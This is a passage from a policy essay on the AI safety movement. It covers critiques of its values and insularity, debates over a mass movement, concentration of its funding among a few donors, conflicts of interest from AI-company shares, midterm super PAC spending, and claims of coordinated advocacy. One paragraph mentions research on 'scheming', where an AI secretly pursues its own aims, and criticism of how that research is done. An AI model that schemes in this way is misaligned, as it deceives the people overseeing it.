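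Cremer and Kemp's evidence that most people don't share these values is at most suggestive. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 percent of whom were men. But philosophers may not be typical of the public, and a survey of an association's members doesn't measure how many outsiders agree with them. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody had measured how many people accept the premises, and that the results of studies of attitudes to future people depended on the wording. Still, it would be surprising if most people held all three beliefs, or thought a billion peaceful years on Earth would be a disaster.

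Cremer and Kemp object that people who study the fate of the whole species are making choices on its behalf. They don't claim that unpopular values must be wrong, only that these choices depend on values. Slower technological progress looks like a danger to a transhumanist and like a precaution to someone who is content with human life as it is. A report that estimates the "existential risk" from AI can make such a value judgment look like a measurement. Bostrom has also discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop people from using extremely dangerous technologies. Some readers would accept such surveillance, and others would find it as bad as the danger it is meant to prevent.

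This matters more because the researchers have influence. Cremer and Kemp note that by 2021 the researchers' ideas had already reached a report by the UN secretary-general and a speech or statement by a British prime minister. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures would be good, and a wider public to help decide which risks to take.

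One of their complaints is now out of date. They wrote that people in the field seldom asked how to stop a dangerous technology because they assumed nobody could. That does not describe PauseAI or the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A lasting ban would prevent the future that techno-utopians hope for, so people who campaign for one are unlikely to be following the techno-utopian approach in its pure form.

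But some of the field's leaders still hold parts of this outlook. Before an invitation-only meeting on existential risk in 2026, the organizers asked attendees to estimate the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100. The median answer among the 59 who let the organizers publish their responses was 25 percent. One attendee said they had not counted a future in which people deliberately handed over control to a successor species that kept many human values. Another wrote that permanent loss of power might not make the future bad. These are only two comments from a selected group, but a legislator who hears that an organization wants to prevent an "existential catastrophe" should ask whether the organization would count rule by well-meaning machines as one.

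### How people came to share a view

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how these ideas became a research field. They concluded that online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions help sustain one another. A student might first read about extinction on a forum, get career advice from people who take it seriously, win a prize from judges who also do, and then go to work for a policy organization. Even without any conspiracy, the student may by then have met few informed people who think the concern is overblown.

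*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, gives examples of how closed the field can be. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also the field's largest funder. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities rarely publish in ordinary academic venues. One reason they gave him was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. An independent researcher hiring for a new team told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger.

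There are good reasons for some of this. Academic review can take months, which is a long time in AI, and few universities were interested when the field began. AI researchers of every kind now post their papers online before review. But a closed circle of researchers also has a weaker claim to expertise. Transformer quotes researchers who examined studies of "scheming," in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They warned that a small, overlapping set of authors, who already expected extremely powerful AI soon, had written most of the studies. They compared this with the 1970s, when some scientists were so eager to find language in apes that they over-interpreted the apes' behavior. They wanted stricter methods because they thought scheming deserved serious study.

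Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a harsher charge in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. They argue that the movements inherited ideas from 20th-century eugenics about improving the human stock, and that these ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can. In their view, talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps the builders avoid being held accountable for the harm they already cause.

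Their argument is strongest on shared ambitions. Some of the people who warn about superintelligence learned from the same books as some of the people building it, and both groups have often assumed that someone will build it. The charge about eugenics is less informative about any one organization. We can't tell what people intend from the origins of their ideas, and someone can join METR out of worry about cyberattacks without having read any of this literature. The charge also doesn't fit organizations that want to ban the technology altogether. Supporting it would require evidence about the particular organization, such as what its leaders have written or how it responds when a proposal to reduce extinction risk would hurt people alive today.

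### When it matters that advocates are unlike the public

The safety organizations can fairly reply that a warning isn't false just because it comes from young men who went to good universities. Cremer and Kemp make the same point. Specialists of any kind are a small and unusual part of the population, and people don't reject a report on a failing bridge just because most of the engineers are men.

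A person also doesn't need unusual values to want to avoid extinction. Cremer and Kemp mention the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could bring, not because it would prevent billions of future lives. A parent can want to avoid extinction without any moral theory, because she wants her children to grow old. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views give people reason to fear extinction, and deny only that many of those views support the wider longtermist concern with the distant future. Signers of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement need to agree only with the first point, so the criticism mostly doesn't apply to it.

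These replies work for claims about danger, but they don't explain why people who are unlike the public should decide how much danger it accepts, or what it should give up to be safer. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that descriptive representation has drawbacks, because a legislature that resembles the people may not contain the most able legislators. She thinks it is still worthwhile in some circumstances, two of which apply to AI.

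One is mistrust. People who have learned to expect contempt or neglect from another group may not talk openly to a representative from that group, and the representative may not understand them when they do. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and now trains people to make videos about AI safety, described this feeling in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, asking how people designing solutions without any "brown people" among them could "know how I feel."

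In Washington, the mistrust is at least as much about politics. A former Biden official told Politico that the left there thinks effective altruists are "the devil," and many in the Trump administration dislike them too. An organization with no conservatives on its staff may have more trouble speaking for the American public than one with too few women, although critics mention the lack of conservatives much less often.

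Mansbridge's other circumstance is when people's interests are "uncrystallized," meaning that they haven't yet worked out what they want and no party has taken up the issue. A representative then has no instructions to follow and has to rely on her own experience. Mansbridge's example is Carol Moseley Braun, the only Black member of the US Senate in 1993, who persuaded her colleagues not to renew a design patent for an emblem that included the Confederate flag. The subject had not come up in her campaign, and most other senators hadn't seen why it mattered.

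AI policy raises many questions like this that few voters have had reason to consider, such as how reliable an AI system should be before a hospital uses it, or how many years of medical progress they would give up to make extinction less likely. If the people who draft the answers all have similar jobs and similar friends, they will probably miss things that would be obvious to others. Transformer lists some people whom AI already harms and who rarely work in AI safety, including women depicted in fake sexual images and workers in Nairobi who screen traumatic material for very low pay.

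The critics are mostly right that the values of an organization's staff shape its priorities, but mostly wrong that they shape its measurements. If METR finds that a model can break into a company's network, the finding would be the same whoever ran the test. But the choice to test for network break-ins rather than something else depends on what the testers worry about. The critics' case is strongest when an organization wants to help set the level of acceptable risk, as the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would. Even then, Mansbridge's argument doesn't require quotas. An official can get much of the benefit by giving seats to people from outside the field and consulting them before the agenda is fixed.

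### Whether to build a mass movement

The organizations could also try to become less narrow, and many people in the field think they should. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, and one of their most common complaints about their own community was that it was too insular. The interviewer chose them partly for their variety of opinion, though nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available.

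Since then, several groups have tried to win over the public, with limited success. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched on Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race. Transformer described them as mostly men and nearly all white.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that these organizations shouldn't try to build a mass movement, because good AI policy has to change as the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be demanding something unworkable. Experts can drop a proposal when the facts change, but people who have marched for it are likely to see this as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, whereas nobody can see whether the risk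 of extinction has fallen.

Leicht also expects that other causes would take over the movement. People are more likely to march about jobs, or about technology companies in general, than about losing control of a superintelligent machine. The protesters would probably embarrass the experts. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can tell them apart, and Leicht doubts the public could do so when the same donors fund both. Opponents could then dismiss even genuine public concern as manufactured.

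In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI issued a statement condemning the attack and all violence. The Center for AI Safety had earlier hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

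Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks that staying out of mass politics is the greater mistake. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organized groups that take part will shape the result. Safety organizations have far less money than the industry, so they need allies who can bring voters and workers. In his view they should start with the people AI is already hurting, because they will fight hardest. He thinks fears about jobs, surveillance and children stem from the same problem that worries safety researchers, which is that a few billionaires and executives are accountable to nobody.

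McCoy and Leicht are mainly arguing about what would work, and McCoy seems right that a small group of experts will struggle to beat a rich industry alone. But a larger movement would not necessarily give the organizations a better claim to represent anyone, because that depends on who would choose its demands. Sherman, who now runs his own organization, was candid that his main concern is extinction, but said "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." A woman who joins because a data center is going up beside her child's school has not asked for a treaty on superintelligence. If the leaders have already chosen the movement's goal, her membership is no evidence that they represent her views.

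If members like her could really set the agenda, the coalition would have a much better claim to speak for them. It might also rank extinction near the bottom of its priorities, which is what Leicht fears. Safety organizations that draw authority from a broad membership can't be sure the members will agree with them.

Leicht suggests supporting several narrower groups, each with a constituency it can credibly speak for. His example is Encode, which combined its identity as a youth organization with work on laws against child sexual abuse material, and he thinks groups of workers or artists could do something similar. He wants these groups partly because they would give the safety organizations political cover, so they could end up with the same divided loyalties as a mass movement. But artists can at least check whether an artists' group that works on copyright speaks for them. If that group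 appears at a hearing on extinction, an official should ask whether the artists wanted it to represent them there.

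## Measuring how far the money comes from a few donors

An organization can hire more broadly and still depend on one family's fortune. In AI safety, that family is most often Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Measuring an organization's dependence on their money is mainly arithmetic, but it requires care because one donor's money can arrive through several funds with different names.

### Where the money comes from

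Coefficient Giving, which distributes much of the couple's wealth, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The head of that work wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that the total for 2026 would pass $1 billion. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

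Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, publishes the fullest list of the other funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1. Its figures are rough, and several are guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
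| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Future of Life Institute | $7M | no figure |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M |

Coefficient gave about 71 percent of the 2025 total, the Survival and Flourishing Fund 6 percent and the Future of Life Institute 1 percent. Manifund's figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general, but Coefficient's share is still 68 percent using the lower figure. The list counts some money twice, as when Coefficient funds an organization that then makes its own grants, and it leaves out most government and corporate funding. The Future of Life Institute's share covers only its grants to others, not its spending on its own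 campaigns.

If the forecasts for 2026 are right, Coefficient's share will fall to about 54 percent even though its giving will more than double. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, would come second with about 13 percent. That estimate is among the least certain in the table, because by November the foundation hadn't published a list of the AI grants it said in June it was finalizing.

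In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving described itself and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding," and said other donors could correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that another fund had paid for some in the meantime. It also said that Good Ventures turns down some promising grants, and that certain conservative policy groups might be a poor fit for it.

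The article appealed for new donors, and Coefficient has found some. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed more than $200 million that year from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, across all its causes. But new donors don't necessarily bring new judgment, since many could follow the same adviser's recommendations. Coefficient's partnerships team advises more than 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety. A recruitment post for its AI teams, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, described dozens of philanthropists hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, and "a tiny number" of advisers able to vet the proposals. A new grantmaker could expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator who proposes it.

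### What a donor can change

A donor's largest effect is on which organizations exist. Coefficient says that part of its job is to help create organizations it thinks are missing. It gave $160 million to start Resolution, an alignment research group, and in September it invited founders to propose other new organizations, with $200 million or more possible for those that grow. It automatically screens out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk from AI. Donors are entitled to specialize, but a legislator who hears the same warning from six nonprofits should find out how many of them the same donor screened. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, attribute part of the field's rise to its closeness to major donors, and contrast this "elite-led project" with movements that began among the public.

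Donors also affect which questions an existing organization takes up. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was at first the Survival and Flourishing Fund's only donor, publishes a list of his priorities, which include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. A researcher willing to work on either liability laws or bias in hiring software has a reason to choose liability laws, because they are on the list. Coefficient's staff also encourage organizations they already fund to ask for more money. After such encouragement, they recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

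Donors can usually stop giving. On September 30, 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its grants for the year. Three days later it withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, citing public statements of his that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF." The case shows how quickly a recipient can lose a grant over something he said. It doesn't show that the fund punishes dissent, since any charity might do the same over a sufficiently ugly remark. Funding can also fall through without a dispute. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks the money never materialized.

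What employees decide not to say is much harder to observe. The best-known testimony is Carla Zoe Cremer's forum post announcing *Democratising Risk*, the paper she wrote with Kemp. It had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers expecting them to disagree. According to Cremer, senior scholars warned privately that criticizing the field's central figures could make it impossible to get money from effective altruist sources such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). She wrote that some people tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending donors, while others thanked her and Kemp but wouldn't have dared to write such a paper themselves. She added that she didn't know whether the fears were justified.

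Several funders replied under the post. William MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to fund more criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. One grantmaker wrote that the paper wouldn't count as a "black mark" in his decisions, and another wrote that whoever had issued the warnings "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy." The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said his organization also wanted to fund critiques. A more critical reader thought the paper was poorly argued and that this explained most of the hostility. He thought funders could legitimately stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments. Someone replied that donors who try to judge the quality of research may end up judging how closely it matches their own views.

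Cremer's post is good evidence that people were afraid, but it offers no evidence that anyone retaliated, since she named no grant that she or Kemp had lost. The funders' answers suggest that they did not want to punish critics. But senior people had already given the warnings without any donor asking them to, and nobody can count the papers that more cautious researchers never wrote. This sort of fear depends less on what donors intend than on how many other funders researchers can apply to.

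### Counting donors properly

An organization's dependence on a few donors can be measured by squaring each donor's share of the budget and adding up the squares. This is more informative than a list of donors on a website, which gives someone who pays for a conference the same space as someone who pays the salaries. Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Dividing one by the sum gives the number of "effective funders," the number of donors giving equal amounts that would produce the same concentration.

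Suppose three funders provide 60, 25 and 15 percent of an organization's budget. The squares are 0.36, 0.0625 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.445, so the organization has about 2.2 effective funders. If the two smaller funders both made their money from shares in the same AI company, a fall in the share price or a damaging report about the company would affect both at once, so it makes sense to treat them as a single funder providing 40 percent. The sum then rises to 0.52, which gives about 1.9 effective funders.

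The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million in its main round of 2026. Tallinn is providing $34.10 million of that, and Moskovitz, who joined as a second donor that year, is providing $29.03 million. Suppose an organization gets half its budget from Coefficient and half from this fund. If all of the Coefficient money is Moskovitz and Tuna's, and the other half follows the round's average mix, the couple's wealth supplies 73 percent of the budget and Tallinn's 27 percent. The organization then has about 1.7 effective funders, compared with 2 if Coefficient and the fund are counted as separate sources.

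An organization can also describe itself as having many funders when one of them gives most of the money. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced its 2025 funding commitments and named Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the text of a September 2025 grant from Coefficient for $28,675,000 over three years. If the announced total includes that grant and was close to $30 million, Coefficient supplied about 95 percent of it, and FAR.AI's new money came from roughly 1.1 effective funders.

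The amounts in Manifund's list give about 1.9 effective funders for the whole field in 2025 and 3 in 2026, if the forecasts hold. Neither number describes any single organization, so an official assessing one would need to ask it what share of its money comes from each funder.

She should also ask how long the money lasts. An organization with a single donor and three years' funding in the bank is freer to annoy that donor than an organization with four donors who all decide each spring whether to renew. Coefficient reports that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, evidently because they see the danger of depending on it. Because of that limit, a dollar from someone else can let a grantee accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. The other donors therefore have more influence than their gifts suggest, though Good Ventures' share stays close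 to half.

### Money from the companies under scrutiny

Donors to AI safety have long had stakes in AI companies. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and that Thiel became the company's first investor. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic) among the others. So people or organizations behind four of the funders in the table bought early shares in a company that some of their grantees examine. The announcement doesn't show who still owns those shares today, but a grantee should be able to find out.

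The sums were small compared with what may be coming. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to list their shares, which would let founders and employees turn their holdings into cash. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces the usual estimate to a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion. Giving away a tenth of that each year would add $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, uses a figure of roughly $40 billion.

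Both numbers come from the same model and depend on the listings going ahead, so Berger's doesn't confirm Ransohoff's. At a payout of 5 percent, the total would be $18.5 billion. Ransohoff thinks it could approach $100 billion if valuations double and people give faster. These figures cover giving to every cause, including malaria and museums, and AI safety might get only a small share. But the whole field expects to receive less than $2 billion in 2026, and a twentieth of $37 billion would be about as much.

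An engineer who gives Anthropic shares to an evaluator needn't ask for anything in return. She probably believes Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, or she would have left, so she will tend to prefer organizations that help it be careful over those that want it closed. If thousands of colleagues feel the same way, evaluators will grow faster than groups campaigning for a halt, even though nobody planned this or behaved badly. An evaluator that relies on these donors also has a reason to worry about publishing something that would sink the share price, because next year's gifts would be worth less.

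The simple measure of concentration doesn't account for donors whose wealth depends on the same company. Ten Anthropic employees who each provide a tenth of a budget count as ten effective funders. If they all still hold most of their wealth in Anthropic shares, it is safer to count them as one.

Employees don't all think alike, and some who signed "Pacing the Frontier" may well fund work that their managers dislike. The financial conflict also shrinks once a donor sells her shares and puts the money elsewhere, although her loyalties may last longer.

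Another problem, according to TNW, is that the budget for checking AI companies would rise and fall with their value. A crash would cut the money for scrutiny just when companies might be tempted to save on safety. Coefficient has so far been only partly protected. Most of its roughly $7 billion in grants since 2014 came from a Facebook fortune, but Facebook's parent company, Meta, now builds advanced AI too.

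On October 22, 2026, Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures will by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that nobody can say their AI policy grants serve a financial interest. This is a serious commitment, because Coefficient expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. It covers Coefficient's own investments, but not shares held by the outside donors it advises. Berger has said more generally that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

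The Astralis Foundation, which works in Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It says more than a dozen donors contribute and none dominates. Its rule is the clearest of these, but as Manifund describes it, the rule would still allow donations from a retired engineer or an early investor with a fortune in shares.

The OpenAI Foundation can't adopt anything similar, since its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience team. Even if the foundation's grants are excellent, an organization that takes one and then evaluates OpenAI's models has a conflict of interest that it needs to declare.

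An intermediary can put some distance between a company and the researchers it pays for. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI tried this in 2023 with a $10 million research fund, which also had philanthropic backers including Tallinn. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* explains that an outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. That arrangement lasted less than two years. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, which the same four companies founded, took over managing the fund.

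Grantees prefer to get only a minority of their funds from any one source, but this doesn't solve the problem either, because an organization could stick to that strictly and still get all its money from different donors' Anthropic shares.

### The democratic objection to large gifts

Some political theorists would object to rich people paying for work that affects everyone, even if an organization had many donors and none owned a share in an AI company. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich describes large foundations as a form of private power that hardly anyone can hold to account. A company that ignores its customers loses sales and a politician who ignores voters can lose office, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. American donors can also deduct their gifts from taxable income, so the public bears part of the cost of choices it has no say in.

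Emma Saunders-Hastings focuses more on the relationships that gifts create. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she argues that donors can gain influence that other citizens lack over public matters, and can treat the people they help paternalistically, even when the help does them good. In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021), Theodore Lechterman argues that citizens lose some of their self-government when a donor's money settles a question they ought to decide together, even if the donor chose wisely.

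How strongly Lechterman's concern applies depends on what the money buys. A donor who pays for a study of deceptive AI models adds to public debate, and other people can ignore the study. The concern applies much more to someone who funds the drafting of a law, or the body that decides whether a company's precautions are good enough.

Berger replies that someone has to go first. He told the news site Semafor that governments move too slowly to build the necessary safeguards and said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." He has a good point. Few governments were interested in the subject ten years ago, and companies have little reason to pay for work that could reveal problems with their products. Coefficient estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024.

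Reich himself accepts a version of this argument. He thinks foundations can justify their privileges by trying out long-term or risky ideas that neither markets nor elected governments would support, and then letting the public decide which to adopt. Some AI safety work has done this. Coefficient paid for Cybench, a set of tests of how well AI models can hack computer systems. National AI safety institutes now use it and can drop it if something better comes along.

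But the argument is much weaker as a reason for a donor to run a project indefinitely than as a reason to start one. Berger observed that the American and British government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Meanwhile, Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. If philanthropists outbid the public bodies that were supposed to take over, they may help prolong the gap they set out to fill. Donors also choose which experiments the public sees, so officials who draw on those experiments are choosing among ideas that already interested a donor.

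Another reply is that grantees don't just repeat their donors' opinions. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which published the complaints about AI safety's insularity. So a grantee can criticize the field its funder built, which counts against any claim that donors dictate what their grantees publish. But this example isn't evidence about organizations that disagreed more deeply and never got a first grant.

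Independent reviewers are also a limited check on donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has two donors, asks outside evaluators to recommend grants. In 2026, the head of the company that runs the process acknowledged a "backlash from some Evaluators" and said the company had not gone ahead with some of the applications they recommended.

### Who spends more on politics

Defenders of the safety organizations often also argue that the AI industry spends far more on politics, so taking away the organizations' rich donors would leave the companies unopposed. The 2026 midterm elections offer a partial check on this argument because both sides set up super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

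Leading the Future, which wants a single, light set of federal rules, raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, founded by two former members of Congress, supports candidates who favor stricter regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that its Public First Action arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. These figures bear out the defenders' claim about fundraising.

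They are wrong about what these two networks spent. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published after the vote, reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* summarizes a CNBC count from federal filings up to October 20. Those totals are lower, but the groups that want stronger safeguards still spent more, at $39 million compared with about $34 million for Leading the Future.

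The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where a committee in the Leading the Future network spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI safety law. An Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost 39 percent to 35. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, as did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats.

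Leading the Future could have spent more. It had $34 million in cash left in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis in The Intercept. That analysis, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), describes the AI super PACs as changing tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties. The network had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules. Totals of its spending based on public filings may therefore be inexact.

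The industry has other committees as well. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that Meta set up its own super PAC to oppose state regulation, and Fox News mentioned another group, backed by Trump allies, that planned to spend $100 million. None of this includes lobbying, which goes on between elections. The industry may well have spent more than its opponents in total, but the figures for the two main networks don't show it.

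They do show that the safety side's political money comes from the industry too. If Anthropic's $40 million is counted as industry money, about $165 million of what the two networks raised came from AI companies and their investors, and at most $40 million came from everyone else. Anthropic has real disagreements with Leading the Future's donors about regulation, but it is still a company asking for rules that would bind both it and its competitors. A candidate who takes Public First's help hasn't escaped the influence of AI companies.

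Money raised for safety can also pay for messages about something else. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group with ties to Public First, ran ads against Representative Lori Trahan over the draft AI bill she had written with Jay Obernolte. The draft would have strengthened federal oversight of the most advanced models in exchange for overriding many state laws. According to Leicht, who acknowledges liking the draft, the ads ignored its safety provisions and linked it to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

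He understands the tactics. The group had allied itself with child safety campaigners and unions to protect state laws, and those allies would never have accepted the trade. But he worries that employees of AI companies will soon have much more to spend on politics and only a handful of established groups to give it to. He wants more groups with different strategies, including some that would accept a compromise like Trahan's. Donors would then have more groups to choose from, but the same few thousand people would still decide which ones to fund.

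## Testing the charge of a coordinated or artificial movement

A few donors pay for much of AI safety. Many critics also claim that the organizations act as one and manufacture the public alarm they cite. If they are right, a legislator who hears the same warning from a research group, a youth group and a conservative group has heard from only one source.

### What the critics allege

Politico brought the charge to Washington in 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had effectively created the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service, through which it was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Critics told Politico they feared that Congress would worry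 about extinction and neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. They also feared licensing rules that only the largest AI companies could meet.

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI czar, made a much broader accusation. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who traced more than $1 billion to a handful of donors. He also cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

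In September 2026, after several AI executives called for slower development, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). A memo circulating in the White House that month claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei among the builders. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the memo was written by a Trump political adviser who doesn't work at the White House, though some news reports have called it a White House memo. It also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds," but doesn't directly tie any of them to Amodei.

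Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, objects mainly to the movement's claim to authority, an objection that applies whether or not its members coordinate. According to The Free Press Journal, he argued in an essay for The Free Press that effective altruists are trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He has also compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, as Yáñez-Richards reported for the news agency EFE. In his view, adherents of both claim special knowledge of the future and conclude that an enlightened few should restrain everyone else for their own good.

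In October 2026, The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the most detailed allegation. It described a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It said they exploited the attack on Hugging Face, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone.

### Four kinds of connection

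These accusations run together four kinds of connection between organizations, and each needs different evidence.

| Connection | What would show it | What it would leave unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Shared beliefs | Similar published views; the same forums and conferences | That anyone acted together |
| Shared funders | Grant databases, tax filings, donor lists | That a funder gave instructions |
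| Open coordination | Joint letters, named organizers, announced partnerships | That anyone deceived the public |
| Hidden control | Orders from an undisclosed sponsor; a secret veto over staff or positions; payments routed to disguise their source | That the group's warnings are false |

Hidden control requires a sponsor that both directs an organization and conceals its role. A trade association's public campaign arm does not qualify, because the association directs it openly. A group whose anonymous donor gives it no instructions does not qualify either. Astroturf is the kind of hidden control in which the sponsor runs a campaign presented as spontaneous and popular.

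The most common mistake is to treat a long list of shared beliefs and funders as a sign of hidden control. AI safety is a small field with one dominant grantmaker, so its members will have worked together, married each other and taken the same money whether or not anyone directs them. Finding fifty such links should therefore barely change an official's estimate of how likely it is that someone directs them. Better evidence would be something more likely to occur if someone did, such as a written instruction, or a set of groups reversing their position the same week their sponsor does.

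Weiss-Blatt's map of the field shows hundreds of organizations, and Roytburg noted that they share similar language "but not necessarily coordination." Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is top-down, not grassroots. That is largely right as a description of where the money comes from. But it doesn't establish Sacks's claim about public opinion, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists have spent in each. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about.

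### The fellows in Congress

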